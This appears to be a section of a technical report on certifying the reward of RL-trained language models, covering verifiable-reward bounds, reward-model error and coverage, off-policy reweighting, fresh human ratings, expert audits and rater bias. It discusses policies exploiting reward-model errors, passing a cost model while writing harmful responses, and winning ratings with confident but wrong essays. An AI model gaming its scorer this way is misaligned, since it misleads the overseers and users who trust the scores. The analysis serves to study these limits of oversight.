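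New prompts must also come from the same distribution as the sample. The 2.5 million Text-to-SQL questions concern 16,583 databases, so the certificate covers further questions about that mix of databases, but not questions about a company's own. It does not cover other domains either, so Zhu and colleagues needed a new sample of prompts with known answers for each domain. They tested each student in the other three domains, and nine of the twelve bounds were above the base model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a bound 25.9 points above the base model in general knowledge. The one trained on Text-to-SQL had a bound 4.0 points below the base model in mathematics.

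It is also unclear how far the method scales. The experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the much larger models companies deploy can be compressed to the same degree without losing reward.

Finally, the theorem covers only the checker's scores, which can be wrong. A program can pass its unit tests and still be faulty, and a query can return the right result on one database by coincidence. If a certificate guarantees that 70% of programs pass, but one passing program in ten is faulty, only 63% of all programs are guaranteed to work. The developer has to measure that fault rate on the trained model's outputs, since training may have raised it. Developers may also care how the model reaches its answers. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* examined two combinatorial problems whose solutions a program could fully verify.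 RLVR improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics instead of new reasoning. A correct certificate of those scores would not show that the model had learned to reason.

The proof allows the scorer to be any fixed function that returns a number between 0 and 1, including a reward model, provided that the developers did not train it on the sampled prompts. With a reward model as the scorer, the theorem certifies the average score on new prompts, which can be well above the average true reward, as in the sky example.

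## Certificates when the reward is human judgement

When no program can check an answer, a certificate of the true reward has to be based on people's judgements. A developer could use the reward model and what is known about its accuracy, old ratings of the reference policy's responses, or new ratings of the trained policy's responses. In the calculations below, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.05. Suppose for now that the raters are right on average, so that a large enough panel would report the true reward, r*.

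### Going through the reward model

A developer can easily estimate a policy's average proxy reward. Subtracting a valid upper bound on the average overestimate would turn that estimate into a certificate. The reward-shift bound limits the average overestimate to the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution multiplied by the coverage coefficient, C. To use this bound, the developer needs a number for each factor.

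Tang and colleagues describe the error as an oracle quantity because it compares r̂ with r*, which preference labels do not normally reveal. The labels show only which of two responses a person preferred. A reward model that agrees with 71% of comparisons might have large errors, or it might have small errors if many of the pairs contain responses with similar r* values.

Ratings on an absolute scale are more useful. Suppose two raters independently score a response s₁ and s₂. The product (r̂ − s₁)(r̂ − s₂) averages to (r̂ − r*)² because the raters' errors are independent and average to zero. With one rater, the average squared difference would also include the variance of that rater's errors. The product lies between −0.25 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the mean squared error. With 10,000 responses rated twice, the allowance for sampling error is 0.015, so even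 if the products averaged zero, the developer could certify only that the root-mean-square error is at most 0.12.

The coverage coefficient is also hard to bound from above. C² equals the average of the probability ratio D_θ/D_train over the policy's own responses, and a developer who knows which models wrote the training responses can compute that ratio for any response. But a sample average doesn't give an upper bound, because a response missing from the sample could have an enormous ratio. The lower bound, C ≥ e^(KL/2), shows how large the coefficient must be at a given KL.

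| Policy KL, in nats | Smallest possible C | Limit on the overestimate if the error is 0.05 | Error needed for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.0082 |
| 10 | 148 | 7.4 | 0.00067 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 1,101 | 0.0000045 |

These are best cases, since C may be larger. At 10 nats the limit is at least 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the certificate is vacuous. The policy may still be good, but the limit has to allow for the possibility that the reward model's errors are concentrated on the responses the policy favours, and the developer has no data to rule this out.

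### PAC-Bayes bounds for reward models

A PAC-Bayes bound over the reward model's weights could put an upper limit on the model's error using its training data. In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) propose a bound of this type for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished answer. The training labels come from programs that check formal logic and proofs, and the bound applies to the model's error on other reasoning tasks.

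The bound adds the training error, the rate at which the programs mislabel steps, the distance between the training and test tasks, a KL term that shrinks as the sample grows, and two terms for the model's complexity. Even if the bound is correct, it limits only how often the model misjudges a step, not how far a policy trained against the model could exploit those misjudgements. To limit that as well, a developer would still have to multiply the bound by something like the coverage coefficient.

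The reported numbers are also inconsistent with the theorem. Rahman and Alsharari report a bound of 0.252 when the distance between training and test tasks is 0.30, which is impossible because the bound is a sum of nonnegative terms that includes this distance. They also report that removing the mislabelling term widens the gap between the bound and the measured error from 2.3 to 4.1, but removing a nonnegative term from an upper bound cannot raise it. The paper's claim that its bounds are tight is therefore poor evidence that reward models can be certified.

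### Reweighting old ratings

A developer can estimate the trained policy's reward without a reward model by using ratings that people gave to the reference policy's responses. The developer multiplies each rating by w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio of the trained policy's probability for that response to the reference policy's. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate. This is convenient for language models because the developer can compute both probabilities exactly.

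This is the offline bandit problem, and researchers have computed certificates for it. The main difficulty is that a response with a tiny probability under the logging policy gets a huge weight. Sakhi and colleagues use clipping, which replaces any logging probability below a threshold τ with τ. Since rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the average estimate, so a lower bound on the reward remains valid.

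The bounds were tested on four labelled data sets converted into bandit problems. The policy receives an item and chooses a label, and the reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.

| Data set | Possible actions | Logged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 57,000 |
| EMNIST-b | 47 | 107,160 |
| NUS-WIDE-128 | 81 | 153,700 |
| Mediamill | 101 | 29,444 |

The aim was to certify that the new policy was better than the logging policy. An older bound, used by London and Sandler, never did this and was vacuous on some data sets. A bound based on Catoni's work succeeded in most cases but sometimes failed when the logging policy nearly always chose the same label for a given item. The researchers' own bound, which accounts for the variance of the weighted rewards, certified an improvement in every setting once they had chosen one of its constants well. They recommend deploying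 a new policy only if its certificate exceeds the old policy's reward, and otherwise collecting more data.

The certificates can be tight. Flynn and colleagues trained neural-network policies on four data sets with 10 or 11 possible actions. They used half of the logged data to choose a prior and a clipping level, and the other half to train the posterior and compute the bound. On one data set, PenDigits, the policy's expected reward was 0.94 and the certified lower bound was 0.91.

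In their other experiments, the lower bounds on expected reward fell rapidly as the number of actions increased from 2 to 50, with 1,000 logged decisions in a problem without contexts and 10,000 in a problem with them. The choice of bound also mattered. With 10 actions and no contexts, two bounds that treated the prior in more elaborate ways averaged −3.6 and −5.6, although every reward was at least 0. A uniform prior did at least as well as any alternative there, because the KL divergence of any posterior over 10 actions from it is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

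A language model has far more than 101 possible responses, and most of them are extremely unlikely. Suppose the reference policy writes a response with probability e^(−50), the trained policy writes it with probability e^(−40), and τ is 0.001. The true ratio is about 22,000, but the clipped weight is practically zero. If all responses are like this, the estimated reward is also practically zero, and the certificate is valid but guarantees almost nothing. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* that a one-sided bound can hold even when the estimator is useless. For example, an estimator that gives every policy a reward of 0 satisfies such a bound because it never overestimates the reward.

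Without clipping, the allowance can grow as 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability that the logging policy gives to any response. Gouverneur and colleagues also give a bound, based on Bernstein's inequality, whose allowance grows only as 1/√ε. No policy can have a KL divergence from the logging policy of more than ln(1/ε) nats, so 1/ε is at least e^KL. For a policy at 10 nats, the developer would need at least 170 million ratings to bring the Bernstein bound's allowance down to 0.1, even if they could choose λ with hindsight.

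### Why reweighting needs about e^KL ratings

The exponential dependence on the policy KL comes from the logged data, not from a weakness in these bounds. Let K be the policy KL and c a modest constant, and consider the responses that are more than e^(K−c) times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. The trained policy's probabilities for these responses add up to at most 1, so the reference policy's add up to at most e^(−(K−c)).

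K is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy's responses. If this log-ratio is usually close to its average, nearly everything the trained policy writes falls in a set of responses that the reference policy produces with probability of roughly e^-K. A dataset of far fewer than e^K rated responses from the reference policy will probably contain none of that set, and reweighting can't replace the missing ratings. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, under this kind of concentration, about e^K samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate reweighting. That is roughly 150 samples at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats.

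The condition on the log-ratio matters because old ratings can still certify some reward for a policy with a large KL from the reference. Suppose a policy matches the reference on four fifths of prompts and has a KL of 100 nats from it on the rest. The policy KL is 20 nats, but the old ratings still apply to the unchanged responses. If those responses have an average rating of 0.9, a developer with 2,000 ratings can certify an overall reward of about 0.69 by counting the changed responses as zero. RLHF usually changes behaviour more evenly than this, though how evenly depends on the training.

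*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) uses rejection sampling to keep each logged record with probability w/B, where B is the largest value that the ratio w can take. The remaining records have the same distribution as records produced by the new policy. On average, one record in B remains. B is at least e^KL, because KL is the average of log w under the new policy and so cannot exceed log B.

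Wan and colleagues use the surviving records to construct an interval for the reward of a single future case, arguing that an average hides how much outcomes vary. With 90% confidence over the draw of the data, for example, the interval will contain the reward in at least 80% of future cases. The procedure first uses part of the surviving records to predict a range for each context. It then widens the range until the number of remaining records outside it is within a limit calculated from a binomial distribution.

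For 80% coverage and 90% confidence, the second step needs at least 11 surviving records. With fewer, the method returns an infinitely wide interval. To expect 11 records to survive, a developer would need about 240,000 logged ratings at 10 nats and about 5.3 billion at 20 nats, not counting any set aside to predict the ranges.

### Rating the policy's own responses

If the trained policy writes the responses itself, every ratio is 1 and the exponential cost disappears. The developer draws n prompts at random, lets the policy write one response to each, and asks a different randomly chosen rater to score each response. For a policy that the developer fixed before collecting these ratings, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

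E_π[r*] ≥ (average rating) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 2,000 ratings the allowance is 0.027, so an average rating of 0.80 certifies a true reward of at least 0.77. The allowance has no KL term, as in a fresh test of an RLVR model, so it is the same whether the policy is 1 nat or 200 nats from the reference.

The bound includes a KL term again if the developer also uses the ratings to choose the policy. Suppose the developer has 100 saved checkpoints, collects ratings of each one's responses to the same 2,000 prompts, and releases the checkpoint with the highest average. A uniform prior over the checkpoints and a posterior that puts all its probability on the winner give a PAC-Bayes KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The allowance rises to √(ln(100/0.05)/4,000), or 0.044. Aouali and colleagues draw the same distinction between evaluation bounds, which hold for one fixed policy, and generalisation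 bounds, which hold for all policies at once and so remain valid when the data are used to choose one.

Rating 100 checkpoints on 2,000 prompts each takes 200,000 ratings. It is cheaper to use a smaller set of ratings to choose one checkpoint, then test only that checkpoint on 2,000 fresh prompts. This also brings the allowance back to 0.027.

The calculation depends on details of how the developer collects the ratings:

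- **Prompts.** Ten responses to each of 200 prompts are not equivalent to one response to each of 2,000. Tang and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of the policy's average on each prompt cannot make up for too few prompts. With 200 prompts the allowance is 0.087, if the developer treats each prompt's average as one case.
- **Raters.** If 20 people each rate 100 responses, one harsh or lenient rater affects 100 scores. Treating each person's average as a single case gives n = 20 and an allowance of 0.27 for the wider population of raters.
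- **Repeated attempts.** A developer who retrains and tests again after each failure has several chances to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5% over five attempts, each test should use δ = 0.01, which raises the allowance with 2,000 ratings to 0.034.

People may find it easier to compare two responses than to score one. The rating can then be 1 if the rater prefers the policy's response to a reference response and 0 otherwise. The same formula gives a certificate for the win rate, which can show that the policy is better than the reference but not that either is good.

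A developer could also automate this test, for example by training a cost model to predict how harmful people would find a response. The developer would release the policy only if an upper confidence limit on its average predicted cost were below some threshold. Such a test can be statistically sound, but it certifies only the cost model's average score. A policy can pass while writing harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless.

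The methods therefore certify different quantities:

| Method | What it certifies | When it becomes uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error multiplied by coverage | A limit on the average overestimate | At about 6 nats with an error of 0.05, or earlier if C exceeds its minimum |
| The bound of Rahman and Alsharari | A reward model's error rate on reasoning steps | When the test tasks differ greatly from the training tasks |
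| Offline bandit bounds | A new policy's average reward, as the log records it | When the policy favours actions that are rare in the log |
| The intervals of Wan and colleagues | A range for the reward of most future cases | When too few logged records survive |
| Fresh human ratings | The average rating that the population of raters would give | When there are too few independent prompts or raters |
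| A fresh test scored by a cost model | The cost model's average output | When the cost model misjudges the policy's responses |

Fresh ratings are the most practical choice for a policy far from the reference. But every method that uses human ratings certifies r* only if the raters are right on average.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose the raters may share a bias b, so that the population's average rating of a response is r* + b. The premises below imply that ratings alone cannot certify r*.

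1. The distribution of ratings for each response depends on the raters' behaviour. It has mean r* + b, and more than one combination of r* and b can produce it.
2. The developer computes the certificate from the ratings, the prompts, the responses and the models' probabilities. None of these reveal how the mean divides into r* and b.
3. The developer's assumptions allow at least two ways of dividing it.
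4. A valid certificate holds with probability at least 95% in every world that the assumptions allow.

The question about the sky provides two such worlds. The raters give each of the three responses the same score in both worlds, and the policy in both is the one trained with β = 0.1.

| | Average rating | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
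| Short explanation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Long, confident essay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Policy's average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The raters are exactly right in world A and fooled by the essay in world B. The developer's inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so any procedure produces each possible certificate with the same probability in both. To be valid in world B, the certificate must be at most 0.51 with probability at least 95%. The same must then hold in world A, where the policy's true reward is 0.82.

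If the developer assumes nothing about b, there is also a possible world in which every response has a true reward of 0 and the ratings are pure bias. A certificate valid in that world must be 0 with probability at least 95%, so it is vacuous. This holds for any number of ratings and any policy KL. More ratings would give the developer a more precise estimate of the rating distribution, but that distribution is the same in both worlds.

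The raters may well be right, as in world A, but their ratings cannot establish that. Mislabelled emails and faulty unit tests cause the same problem, but people usually have better reasons to trust email labels and unit tests.

The argument does not apply if the designers want only what a certain population of raters would approve of, because r* is then that population's average rating and b is zero. Fresh ratings then certify the true reward in full. This aim makes sense for some products, such as a tool that suggests holiday destinations. It is less plausible for medical advice, where the designers want answers that are correct and not merely convincing.

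### Assuming a limit on the bias

If the developer can justify a limit on b, that limits how much the true reward can differ between the worlds that fit the ratings. Suppose the raters overrate the policy's responses by at most 0.1 on average. With 2,000 fresh ratings averaging 0.80, the certificate is 0.80 − 0.027 − 0.1, or about 0.67, where the 0.027 allows for sampling error. The certificate depends on the assumed limit being correct, which the developer cannot check from the ratings.

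The limit also has to apply to the trained policy's responses. In world B, the raters underrate the reference policy's responses by 0.07 on average and overrate the trained policy's by 0.31. A developer who studied the raters' bias before training would have concluded that they were, if anything, too strict.

The bound for fixed errors, m + σ√(2·KL), can provide such a limit if the developer knows the bias's mean m and scale σ on the reference policy's responses. In world B, with m = −0.07, σ = 0.4 and a policy KL of 1.05 nats, the limit is 0.51. With 2,000 ratings averaging 0.82, the certificate is about 0.28. The true reward is 0.51, so the certificate is valid and informative, but the developer needs a source other than the raters for m and σ.

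Comparing the policy with the reference removes any bias that affects both equally, but not the bias that training has exploited. In world B, the raters overstate the improvement by 0.38, more than they overstate the policy's own reward.

### Auditing with better judges

A developer can ask better judges to check a random sample of the policy's responses instead of assuming a limit. These judges might be specialists who have an hour for each response and can look things up. Suppose they judge only 200 responses because they are expensive. Hoeffding's allowance is then 0.087, so an average score of 0.52 from the experts certifies an expected score of at least 0.43.

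This certificate uses none of the 2,000 ordinary ratings. The developer could use them by calculating the ordinary score minus the expert score for each of the 200 audited responses, then subtracting the average difference from the average ordinary rating. This helps if the differences vary less than the expert scores. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the differences and 0.4 for the expert scores, 200 audits give the average difference a standard error of 0.007, compared with 0.028 for the average expert score. Hoeffding's inequality would not give a tighter bound as a result, because it depends on the range of possible differences, which is −1 to 1, and not on their variance. The developer would need an inequality that uses the observed variance, and the resulting bound would still have to allow for rare, large disagreements that the audit missed.

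The two-worlds argument then applies to the experts. Two worlds are now indistinguishable only if they produce the same expert scores as well as the same ordinary ratings, so we can tell worlds A and B apart if the experts see through the essay. The experts' own bias remains uncertain. An audit therefore helps whenever the experts are less biased than the raters, and it helps least on questions where the experts are fooled in the same way as the raters or where nobody can judge the policy's answers.

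### Waiting for outcomes

Some answers can be checked later by seeing whether a forecast came true, a repaired program kept running, or a laboratory test confirmed a diagnosis. If the outcome is what the designers care about, it measures r* directly and the bias disappears. With 2,000 outcomes averaging 0.9, the developer can certify an expected reward of about 0.87 on tasks of that kind.

The certificate does not cover tasks without checkable outcomes. If these make up 70% of what users ask, and the developer assumes nothing about them, the certified reward over all tasks is 0.3 × 0.87, or 0.26. The developer can also measure how far the raters' scores depart from the outcomes on checkable tasks, and assume that their bias is similar on the rest. But the bias may be larger there, because people get less practice at spotting bad answers when they never find out which answers were wrong.
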